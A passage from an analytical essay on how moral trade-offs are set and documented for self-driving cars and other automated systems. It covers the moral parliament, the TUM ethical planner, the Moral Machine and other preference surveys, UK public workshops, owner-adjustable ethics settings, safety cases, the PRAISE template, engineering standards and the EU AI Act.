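Newberry and Ord propose a different way to combine theories. The decision-maker imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea and, in an early account, described it as "a kind of metaphor" (Bostrom, 2009).

The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small party could win such a lottery, so the larger parties have a reason to offer it concessions. The option with the most votes actually wins, which avoids the risk of picking one that almost everybody opposes.

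With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, theory A has 60 delegates and theory B has 40. Suppose somebody proposes a compromise, W, in which cars turn left only when the gap in traffic is long. W scores 8.5 under A and 4 under B. If the parties can't agree, each votes for its favourite option and the lottery decides the outcome.

| Party | Expected score from the lottery | Score from the compromise |
|---|---|---|
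| Theory A | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Theory B | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 | 4.0 |

Both parties do better with the compromise, so they vote for it. Expected choiceworthiness would narrowly reject it, because W gets 6.7 and driving around the block gets 6.8. The parliament reached its decision without comparing A's points with B's, so it doesn't need a common scale. A theory also doesn't get more delegates when it implies that the stakes are enormous, which keeps concern for insects from dominating the decision.

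The designers still have to set the credences, which determine how many delegates each moral theory gets. They also need a voting rule, and Newberry and Ord concede that finding the best one may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. A real committee could not use their rule, which depends on delegates believing that a lottery will decide the vote, because its members would soon notice that the lottery never takes place.

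The parliament can also be inconsistent. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks three driving policies, from best to worst, P, Q, R; the second ranks them Q, R, P; and the third ranks them R, P, Q. Two thirds of the delegates prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to P. If the parliament votes on two policies at a time, the winner depends on which pair comes first. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect and say it is almost unavoidable for any method that resists extreme theories. Considering every future decision at once would solve the problem, but nobody could do that.

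MacAskill and colleagues accept that their own account can produce circular rankings too. This matters more for a regulator than for someone making an everyday personal choice, because a regulator that compares manufacturers' policies in pairs should not reach a different decision depending on which manufacturer applied first.

### A car that combines several principles

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich have turned several moral principles into working software. Their planner, which they describe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, generates many possible paths for the car at each time step. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user:

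risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, which the researchers estimated from US crash records using the speeds and masses involved, the collision angle, and the point of impact on the vehicle. They left out age and sex, and chose not to rank death against lifelong disability. But they measured harm as the probability of a serious injury or worse, so in practice a death counts the same as a serious injury that the victim survives, which is also a value judgement, though a less visible one.

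The planner first looks for paths on which the risk stays below a maximum acceptable level. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. The limit has to be above zero, or the car would never move. Among the acceptable paths, the planner chooses the one with the lowest total penalty for risk, delay and discomfort. If no path is acceptable, it considers only risk, which is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

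The w's are weights, and each J represents a moral principle:

- J_B is the average risk to all road users, which a utilitarian would want to reduce.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises inequality.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It gives priority to whoever would be worst off.
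- J_R gives less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The weights can matter more than the choice of principles. In an invented example, a car can take one of two paths past a cyclist, and the paths differ only in their average risk and in how unequally they distribute that risk.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | J_B | J_E | Total if w_B = 1 and w_E = 1 | Total if w_B = 1 and w_E = 0.25 |
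|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, the planner takes path 2. This triples the passenger's risk without reducing the cyclist's, but it makes the two risks equal. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many consider it a serious objection to valuing equality for its own sake. With a quarter of the weight on equality, the planner takes path 1, even though it combines the same respectable principles.

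Equal weights also don't give the principles equal influence, because the terms differ in size. If a collision has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a harm of 0.5, its risk is 0.0005. The worst-off term ignores the probability, so it is 0.5 when γ is 1, a thousand times larger than the risk, and about 0.001 when γ is 10. An engineer who adjusts γ is therefore deciding how much priority to give the worst off, although γ looks like a technical setting.

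The responsibility term has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues intended that increasing the risk to a responsible person should never lower the car's total penalty. But in their preprint, J_B is an average and J_R is a sum. With four road users, each person's risk counts for a quarter in J_B, so if J_R subtracts half of a jaywalker's risk, the total penalty falls as that risk rises. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix this. The mismatch may be only an error in the printed formula, but copying it into software would be dangerous.

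The researchers tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that did not consider risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, and put other people, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. However, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists in simulated crashes was similar under the two planners, perhaps because there were few crashes to compare.

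The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. The results also come from a single set of weights, which the researchers set equal as an example. They write that the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a "social consensus agreed upon by all road users", and suggest that different countries, or even individuals, might want different ones.

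In announcing the work, TUM (2023) said the next step was to try the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis (2024), *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, also covers the framework. In their 2026 simulations, Tolksdorf and colleagues examined the related question of whose risk a car should count.

### Does having the right answer entitle anyone to impose it?

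Himmelreich argues that all such procedures leave out the political side of the trade-off. One person can answer the moral question of whether to eat meat, but how a country should regulate meat is a political question. Even people who all thought eating meat was wrong might deny that a private company had the authority to restrict it. Self-driving software is more like regulation than a personal choice, because it settles centrally what millions of drivers used to decide for themselves.

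A political decision has to take into account that people with different experience often disagree for good reasons. It should respect individual agency by leaving people some freedom to act on their own values, even if they make mistakes. Whoever makes the decision also needs legitimate authority.

Himmelreich suggests letting passengers choose some of the settings, which would respect their agency. This works well for a passenger who wants to go around the block and arrive later, but less well for one who wants to dart through small gaps, because the oncoming driver shares the danger and has no say. For decisions that affect basic goods such as safety and liberty, Himmelreich wants companies to share control through regulation, participation by affected groups or public deliberation, but leaves the details to later work.

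One reply is that a legitimate decision can still be wrong. The FAA had the legal authority to certify the 737 MAX, but that did not make the aircraft safe. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related distinction in his criticism of Rawls, which Daniels discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rules for running a society must account for practical facts, such as whether people will follow them, so Cohen thought the best rules to adopt might not be what justice itself requires.

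Himmelreich could accept this, and says that some moral theories rest on better arguments than others. People have a reason to go along with a legitimate authority's decision for now, but can still argue that the decision is mistaken. For example, a patient who lost priority under the new US lung score can recognise the board's right to set the weights and still argue that it set them badly. To do that, the patient needs moral arguments as well as a right of appeal.

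### Replacing a decider or disciplining one

A philosophical procedure can't replace the people who make the trade-off, because each procedure needs someone to supply the value of a wasted hour, the starting judgements, the credences or the weights. It can make them state their assumptions and check them against cases they had not considered. Reflective equilibrium is probably the most useful for a design team, since it needs no numerical credences and can show that a formula leads to results nobody would defend, as in the case of the two paths past the cyclist. Expected choiceworthiness is more useful for finding out whether a disagreement affects the decision.

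The procedure does little to constrain a decision-maker who works alone. A company that wants its cars to turn left can report a credence of 0.7 in theory A, and nobody can prove that its real credence is 0.5. It would be harder for the company to use the calculation to justify the choice it wanted if it also had to disclose that the procedure favors turning left only when that credence is above two thirds, and to explain to oncoming drivers why it is that confident.

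## Should the public or the user decide?

The people who will live with the machine are an obvious source of the weights a philosophical procedure needs. Researchers and governments have sought the public's views through online surveys, workshops, and experiments that turn people's choices into weights for software. Some philosophers and lawyers would instead let each car's owner choose.

### The Moral Machine

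In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put a game called the Moral Machine online. It shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and players choose the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 of these scenarios. The researchers varied nine factors, including how many people are on each side, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and their age, sex, fitness and social status.

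*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When a crash forced a choice between young and old, they spared the young about three times in four, a 49-percentage-point difference in the chance of being spared. They also preferred, less strongly, to spare women over men, fit people over unfit ones, and executives over homeless people.

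The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters: Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (mostly Latin America). The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Players in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between people of high and low status.

The players were people with internet access who had heard of the game, not a random sample, and one country supplied 448,125 of them while another supplied 101. This may affect the strength of the preferences more than their direction. Among the almost 500,000 players who also answered questions about themselves, no preference reversed between men and women, rich and poor, or religious and non-religious players.

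The scenarios are a bigger problem. Like other crash dilemmas, they assume an artificial certainty, since a real car would not know who is an executive. Players also had to choose one group over the other. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat the two groups equally, and most did so for characteristics such as sex and status. Many of the game's weaker preferences may therefore come from people who would rather not have made the distinction.

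Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must follow the results. They point out that the preference for children clashes with Germany's ban on distinctions by personal features. They argue that a government that keeps such a ban should be ready to explain it, because the public will be angry the first time a car sacrifices a child. Using the data to identify which decisions a government will have to defend is modest and sensible.

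### From answers to votes

Edmond Awad has described the experiment's original purpose as purely descriptive. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that he and two of his co-authors also proposed using the data to automate decisions. That proposal appears in a paper by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They argue that if ethicists can't agree on the right principles, software can use the combined opinions of society. The system would act only when a car had no way to avoid the dilemma and the law gave no answer. It works in four steps:

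1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons by 1.3 million people.
2. For each voter, a program estimates how much weight that person gives to each feature, such as the number of children killed. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features.
3. The program averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

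The averaging happens in advance because a car could not run 1.3 million models in a split second. The researchers proved that, within their model, the outcome with the highest average score would be a winner under all the common voting rules, so nobody has to argue about which rule to use. Removing a losing outcome also doesn't change the winner, whereas it could when a designer put moral theories on a common scale.

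The system picked the same winner as a full vote in 98.2% of tests with two outcomes and 95.1% of tests with ten. But the full vote was simulated with the models from step 2, so these results show only that averaging loses little information. Whether the real voters would have agreed is unknown, because the researchers say they had no way to test it, and the results don't measure whether the choices were right. The individual models may also be poor. In tests with simulated voters, 30 comparisons per voter produced the right winner 84.3% of the time, and the real voters made only about 14 each.

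Averaging also differs from an ordinary election. In this invented example, three voters choose between outcomes A and B.

| Voter | Score for A minus score for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 62% |
| 2 | +0.3 | 62% |
| 3 | −1.2 | 12% |
| Average weights | −0.2 | 42% |

Two of the three lean towards A, but the car chooses B. That might be fair if voter 3 cares more than the others. But the model infers the size of the gap from how predictably a person answers, so a player who always spares women without much thought can outweigh two who find the choice difficult.

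### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried a similar idea in medicine in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney. Several sets often tie, and standard software picks one arbitrarily.

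The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics should affect a patient's priority. Age was the most common answer, perhaps because the researchers had given it as an example, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Respondents chose the young, healthy, light drinker 94.0% of the time and the old, heavy drinker with cancer 6.4% of the time.

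A standard formula turned these choices into a score p for each type of patient:

probability of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

The most popular type scored 1. The second most popular, a young light drinker with cancer in remission, scored 0.236, so the formula predicts that 81% of people would choose the first over the second. The least popular scored 0.003.

Noothigattu and colleagues object that these scores don't measure how much good a transplant does. Even if 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's transplant isn't necessarily worth nine times as much. The objection is less serious here because Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between equally large sets of swaps, so the software couldn't trade two low-scoring patients for one high-scoring patient. When they replaced the scores with almost equal numbers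 in the same order, the results hardly changed.

In simulations, the software found a kidney for about 61.7% of patients whether or not it used the scores to break ties. When it used them, the most popular type of patient got a kidney nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as pairs with a type O patient. For those patients, the tie-breaker could determine whether they got a transplant.

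The researchers advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their respondents were online workers who may not represent the public, and they had no expert advice on, for example, the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They also spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, or at most 15 seconds per comparison.

### What does 63.8% accuracy show?

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) set out to find weights for an Ethical Goal Function, a formula that scores each of a self-driving car's options by its moral features. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, and gave each of them 24 written dilemmas. The options differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, the legality of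 the car's action, and environmental harm.

They fitted the weights to four fifths of the answers and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times with a different fifth held back. On average, the model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, with a range from 57.5% to 66.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. They excluded from the test the 3.4% of answers in which people declined to choose either action.

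The result justifies concluding that the participants weren't choosing at random and that the six features partly explain their choices. It is weak support for putting the weights in a car, because the car would go against the participant's own choice more than a third of the time.

A more complicated model might not do much better, because the participants disagreed with each other. If people split 65 to 35 on a dilemma, no single answer can match more than 65% of them. Gros and colleagues measured agreement at 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, a rough calculation from that figure gives a best possible score of between 65% and 77% for any single set of weights. Much of the model's error therefore probably comes from real moral disagreement, which more data would measure better but not remove.

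Even 100% accuracy would only show that the model could predict what people choose, and people may choose badly. Several participants questioned whether it was right to give priority to younger people, yet age clearly affected their choices. Some said they might answer differently if they saw the same dilemma again. The researchers present the model as a first step. They plan to show people its decisions and the reasons for them, and revise it in response.

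### Six workshops in three places

The British government held public workshops while it was drafting its safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops, two each in the city of Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. In each place, one workshop was for drivers and the other for non-drivers. The 84 participants heard about the technology, questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed road incidents. They also considered whether "careful and competent" human driving was a reasonable benchmark for a self-driving vehicle.

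| Is the benchmark reasonable? | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the new support seems to have come from people who had been unsure, as one would hope from a discussion. But that support depended on how the organisers explained "careful and competent". Many participants first took the phrase to mean an average driver, and thought that standard too low. They became more favourable after seeing a graph that placed it well above average, as a "golden standard".

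It is hard to know what people approved when they accepted the benchmark. The researchers conclude that the criteria should make clear that the benchmark matches only the very best drivers. The Department for Transport's draft principles describe careful and competent drivers as better than average, a much weaker claim. Someone in Stirling who accepted the benchmark as equivalent to the top 5% of drivers has not necessarily accepted the draft's weaker standard.

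Information did not settle every disagreement about how much risk was acceptable, even when people agreed on the facts. Most of the drivers thought that most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. When the organisers showed them the same casualty figures, people who already trusted drivers tended to find the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who did not trust them found it high.

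Participants agreed more on who should decide. They wanted the government to set the benchmark and an independent body to check it, and they strongly opposed letting companies assess themselves. When the organisers asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety results. Participants also wanted the data to be public, even if they might never look at it.

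Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate to others. The Department for Transport built its draft principles around five kinds of behaviour that came up in the workshops and in its call for evidence. The researchers had recommended defining measurable safety outcomes, but the draft adds no such outcomes to the two general aims already in the law.

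The workshops produced more considered judgements than the online surveys did, because participants could ask what a term meant, hear from people with different experience and change their minds. A player who misunderstands a Moral Machine dilemma adds a mistaken vote. But 84 people are too few to represent a country, as the researchers acknowledge, and a single misleading graph could influence all of them. Surveys are better for measuring how common a view is, and workshops are better for finding out whether people still hold it after learning more.

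### Letting owners choose

The philosopher Jason Millar devised the tunnel dilemma, in which a car must kill either a child or its passenger. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2014), he argues that an engineer who chooses between them in advance makes a deeply personal moral decision on the passenger's behalf, much as a doctor would by choosing a treatment without the patient's consent. He thinks designers should leave such decisions to the user where they can. The comparison with medicine works for the passenger's own life, but not for the child's, because the child has not consented either.

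Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose giving self-driving cars a dial that sets how the software weighs lives. One end favours other people, the middle counts everyone equally, and the other end favours the passengers. Their reasons are partly legal. Many legal systems excuse a person in sudden danger who saves their own life at somebody else's expense, but that excuse fits poorly when a programmer makes the choice years earlier. The dial would return the choice, and some of the responsibility, to the person in the car. It would also make it easy to identify who chose the setting, though an owner may have little idea what a given position will do on the road.

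Many owners would probably set their cars to protect themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys in the United States. In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in another, participants' median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and a family member was 19 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

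*Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (Gogoll and Müller, 2017) argues that free choice would therefore leave everybody worse off. The invented figures below show an owner's yearly risk of death per million.

| Owner's setting | If other owners choose impartial | If other owners choose selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 10 | 18 |
| Selfish | 8 | 15 |

Each owner is safer with the selfish setting, whatever the others choose. But if everybody chooses it, everybody's risk is 15 instead of 10. So each owner has a selfish reason to support a law requiring the impartial setting. Whether real traffic has this structure depends on how much protection a car gains by endangering others. Simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues suggest that it may, because when the car counted everybody's risk, other people usually gained more than the car lost.

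A compulsory setting could also put buyers off. In another of Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 if the government required the car to sacrifice passengers to save more people, and 59 if it didn't. If the cars are safer than human drivers, lower sales would lead to more deaths. But the respondents were answering vivid questions about dying, and had probably never ridden in a self-driving car. A rule about how much room to leave a cyclist might not affect sales.

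A compromise would be to let owners turn the dial only from impartial towards altruistic. They could then accept more risk themselves to protect others, but could not shift risk onto people who had no say. This would still need limits, because the owner's passengers, who may be children, would share the added risk. The government would also have to define the impartial setting, including how many minor injuries count as much as a serious one.

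### Preferences that should not count

If the public's answers are prejudiced, averaging more of them will not remove the prejudice. The simplest protection is to exclude certain personal characteristics from the decision, as Germany requires for self-driving cars. If owners could adjust the trade-offs themselves, the same exclusion would be needed, or some might ask for a setting that spares people like themselves.

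Freedman and colleagues added another protection by asking which characteristics should count before asking anyone to compare patients. Most people did not find race acceptable. But this filter relies on the same public opinion that it is meant to check. Seven people supported considering "societal contribution", a criterion much like those that made the Seattle dialysis committee notorious, and three opposed it. Nine supported considering criminal record and four opposed it. The researchers left both out of the comparisons only because few people had mentioned them.

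It is still worth asking people about their principles as well as about specific cases. If people say age should not count but then choose by age, a designer who has only their choices will build in a rule they might reject. When their principles and choices conflict, the designer can ask them which they stand by, as in reflective equilibrium.

### People who bear the risk but have no say

An owner's dial does worst on this test, because it gives pedestrians no say. The surveys do better, but their respondents tend to be whoever is easiest to reach. The kidney study didn't require respondents to be waiting for a kidney. Only 8% of the participants in the Dutch study relied mainly on a car, so it largely left out people who would regularly ride in one.

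The British organisers deliberately sought out non-drivers, who face danger from cars without the convenience of driving one. But they found only 11 in rural Norfolk, compared with 15 drivers, partly because the journey to the venue discouraged people from attending. The people they missed may be among those who would benefit most from a self-driving bus.

Noothigattu and colleagues describe a later project that dealt with this more directly. A food charity in Pittsburgh wanted an algorithm to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons each, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. Consulting the people affected is much easier for a charity than for a car company, whose vehicles may endanger anybody who crosses a road.

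### Who writes the question?

The organisers decide what people can choose between, whichever method they use. The Moral Machine included social status but not race. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that omitting race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice, so the resulting values are not simply those of the public. Most people would agree with that choice, but the researchers made it before anyone took part. The stakeholders who compared aircraft collision avoidance designs also saw only those that engineers had selected.

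Gros and colleagues never paired an option involving death or serious injury with one involving a minor injury or none, because they expected physical harm to outweigh everything else. Their model assumes that the option with less severe harm is preferred. This design seems sensible, but it leaves out the most important question. A carmaker could not use their data to decide how many whiplash injuries are worth accepting to prevent one pedestrian's death.

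Letting participants change the question helps. Participants in the first stage of the kidney study proposed the characteristics themselves, and the Dutch researchers added environmental harm because earlier participants had suggested it. In Britain, participants could say that "careful and competent" was too vague or too low, and many did. But the organisers asked them how safe a self-driving vehicle should be overall, not how many extra rear-end crashes would be acceptable to spare one pedestrian. An engineer needs that second answer to set the threshold for hard braking.

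## What should the record of a value trade-off contain?

Whoever sets a threshold, other people will later need to know what they chose and why. Engineers who inherited TCAS, the collision warning system, could not tell why some of its thresholds existed, and Lepird published weights for TCAS's successor without naming what they measured. Standards and laws already make companies document their systems extensively, but most of this paperwork records the technical result, such as how many cases an alarm misses, better than it records the judgement that this many misses is acceptable.

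### Safety cases

The new UN rules for self-driving vehicles require manufacturers to argue in a safety case that their system is safe enough. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Regulators in aviation, defence and healthcare often use safety cases to decide whether to approve a system.

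Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, in a notation that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. At the top is the goal, which is the claim they want to support. A strategy explains how they will support it, and they split the goal into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. Notes at the side give the context, including what the terms mean. For the invented hospital alarm, the tree might look like this:

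- Goal: the alarm is acceptably safe on adult wards at a threshold of 0.05.
  - Context: "acceptably safe" means that the alarm misses at most 25 of every 200 ill patients and that nurses can answer every alarm within ten minutes.
  - Strategy: consider each way in which the alarm could harm a patient.
    - Smaller goal: the alarm misses few enough ill patients. Evidence: in the records of 10,000 past patients, it missed 20 out of 200.
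    - Smaller goal: nurses can cope with the false alarms. Evidence: in a two-week trial, they answered every alarm within ten minutes.

A reviewer can easily challenge this argument, for example by asking whether the past patients resemble the current ones. But the value judgement is in the note defining "acceptably safe". If the hospital had set the limit at 60 missed patients instead of 25, a threshold of 0.20 could also have counted as acceptably safe. The notation has a symbol for justifying such a limit, but engineers can complete a tidy case without explaining why they chose 25 or what else they considered.

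Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, describe a six-step method for building a safety case in which evidence comes last. The hospital would have to defend its 25 in the second step, which is to define the basis for the goal. Model cards and datasheets are standard forms for describing a model or its training data. Burr and Leslie consider them useful but "nowhere near enough", because a team also has to think about values while it is still designing the system.

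### The PRAISE template

Porter and colleagues' own template, PRAISE, extends the safety case to the question of whether using a system is ethical. They count a use as ethically acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to go ahead, an idea they take partly from T. M. Scanlon. A team supports that claim by arguing for four principles:

- Beneficence: the people affected should benefit.
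- Non-maleficence: the system should not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: they should keep control over their own lives.
- Justice: the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy should be fairly distributed.

A supporting principle, transparency, covers both how the machine works and why people made each design decision.

The example is an invented robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. For each affected group, the team lists the kinds of benefit and harm, how likely each is and how much it matters to the group. For autonomy, the team asks whether people have consented, whether they can stop a malfunctioning car, and whether the car responds to considerations they would endorse. For instance, someone travelling alone at night might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party.

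The result is three tables, which the team then reads together. This is a condensed version, without the autonomy table.

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible harms | What the team might have to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper and more convenient travel | Crashes, loss of privacy | Cars that some disabled people cannot use |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Crashes, filming by the cars' cameras | Too little benefit for the risk |
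| Human taxi drivers | Perhaps none | Loss of work | No retraining or other compensation |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Lawsuits, damage to reputation | |

Porter and colleagues don't allow the team to simply add up benefits and harms, since the passengers' convenience could then cancel out the taxi drivers' lost work. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must get a larger benefit or some compensation. If the team can't meet these conditions by changing the car, its use or its surroundings, it should not launch the service. It must also check that the service doesn't entrench existing inequalities, for example by making low-income residents travel further to find affordable transport.

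Experts and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, then use reflective equilibrium to agree on further changes. Residents might accept the taxis if the council monitors air quality, publishes the figures and reconsiders the service if the air falls below an agreed standard. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to take part and stop the richest party from dominating.

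This is a good way to record who gains and who loses. The German ethics commission also protected people who take no part in traffic, but PRAISE requires a team to write down who they are. PRAISE is much weaker on amounts. Porter and colleagues admit that they have no settled way to measure non-financial benefits or non-physical harms, and a table with "safer streets" in one column and "loss of work" in another doesn't show how much safer the streets must be to justify a given loss of work. They also leave responsibility to a separate argument, so a team could complete the template without naming who made the decision. They don't settle how far the list of groups should extend, which could include the miners who dig up minerals for the cars, or future generations.

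### Two engineering standards

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, comes closer to requiring a written trade-off. The manufacturer must set criteria for acceptable risk, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and reduce the risks that exceed the criteria. It must also check whether a safety measure creates new risks, such as the false alarms added by lowering an alarm threshold. If a remaining risk is still too high and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefits outweigh it. Finally, the manufacturer judges all the remaining risks together against the benefits and keeps the results in a risk management file.

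The standard leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable, and its benefit test applies to one design at a time. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20 might both do more good than harm compared with having no alarm, so the manufacturer could justify either one in its file without explaining why it preferred that one to the other.

Under IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, a project team asks the people affected what they care about, ranks those values and turns them into requirements for the engineers. The team keeps the values, the decisions about them and their links to the requirements in a value register. An engineer who wants to change a threshold years later can then look up which value it protects.

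But a ranking doesn't show how much of one value to trade for another. A team that ranks timely treatment above nurses' time could still treat a missed case as being as bad as 4 false alarms or 19, and those ratios lead to different thresholds.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include what the system "is designed to optimise for", the key design choices and their rationale, and "any possible trade-off" between technical methods of meeting the act's requirements.

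That last phrase covers only choices between technical ways of complying, such as using a less accurate model because doctors can interpret it more easily. Counting a missed case as equal to 19 false alarms is not clearly a choice of that kind. A provider should probably explain the ratio anyway, as part of what the system optimises for, but an undemanding inspector might accept "we gave priority to catching cases". The annex does require accuracy figures for the particular groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, which helps to show who is worse off under the trade-off. It also requires the people responsible to sign the test reports, but it doesn't require anyone to sign the trade-off.

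These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that AI medical devices remain under the high-risk rules, so a hospital alarm would usually be in the later group.

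Some systems will be exempt for longer. A manufacturer that lawfully sells even one unit of an alarm before August 2028 can keep selling that model without the new documentation until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows the Commission to limit the documentation duty where product law already protects people equally well, and lets smaller companies use a simplified form.

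The documentation duty does not directly apply to cars and aircraft, which the act lists separately. But EU lawmakers must take the act's requirements into account when they write new rules for AI safety components in those products, so a carmaker may one day have to explain its trade-offs under those rules.

### Speed against accuracy in self-driving cars

Cooper and Levy (2022) argue in *Fast or Accurate?* that outsiders could challenge a self-driving car's design through the trade-off between how quickly the car decides and how accurately it perceives the road. The car's cameras, radar and laser sensors record different things at slightly different moments. Their readings may conflict, and reconciling them takes time. Cooper and Levy borrow a comparison with several photographers who must combine their pictures of a sky full of migrating birds and may include the same bird twice if they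 hurry.

Other computer networks face the same trade-off. A cash machine is fairly slow because the bank wants the balance to be right, while a social media site may show comments in the wrong order because its owners want it to respond instantly. For a car, the best setting depends on where it is. On an empty country road, it may be safer to spend longer working out whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian. In a busy city, an extra half-second could be fatal, since a car at 30 mph travels nearly 7 metres in that time.

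Companies can present this setting as a technical detail, which keeps a choice between safety and efficiency out of public debate. Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that show regulators how a given car makes the choice. Regulators could then set standards before the car goes on sale. After a crash, investigators could tell a poor trade-off from a software bug or a broken sensor. Telling these causes apart matters particularly in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars and the road safety regulator relies mostly on recalls.

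Their main example is the Uber crash in Tempe, which they attribute largely to sensors that disagreed about whether a pedestrian was there. The NTSB's findings only partly support this. The software had detected Elaine Herzberg but kept losing track of her path, which was more a design fault than a trade-off. Uber's one-second delay before hard braking supports their argument better, because it gave up a faster response for more certainty. An outsider who knew about the delay could have asked why it was a full second and why it applied everywhere.

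A tool that measured the delay would not reveal Uber's reasons for it, so the company would still have to write them down. Cooper and Levy accept that transparency alone doesn't produce accountability.

### A record for the hospital alarm

A useful record would combine the strengths of these formats and add an exchange ratio, the rejected options and the name of whoever made the decision. Suppose the hospital with 10,000 patients, 200 of them ill, considers a threshold of 0.10 in addition to 0.20 and 0.05.

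| Threshold | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra case caught, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
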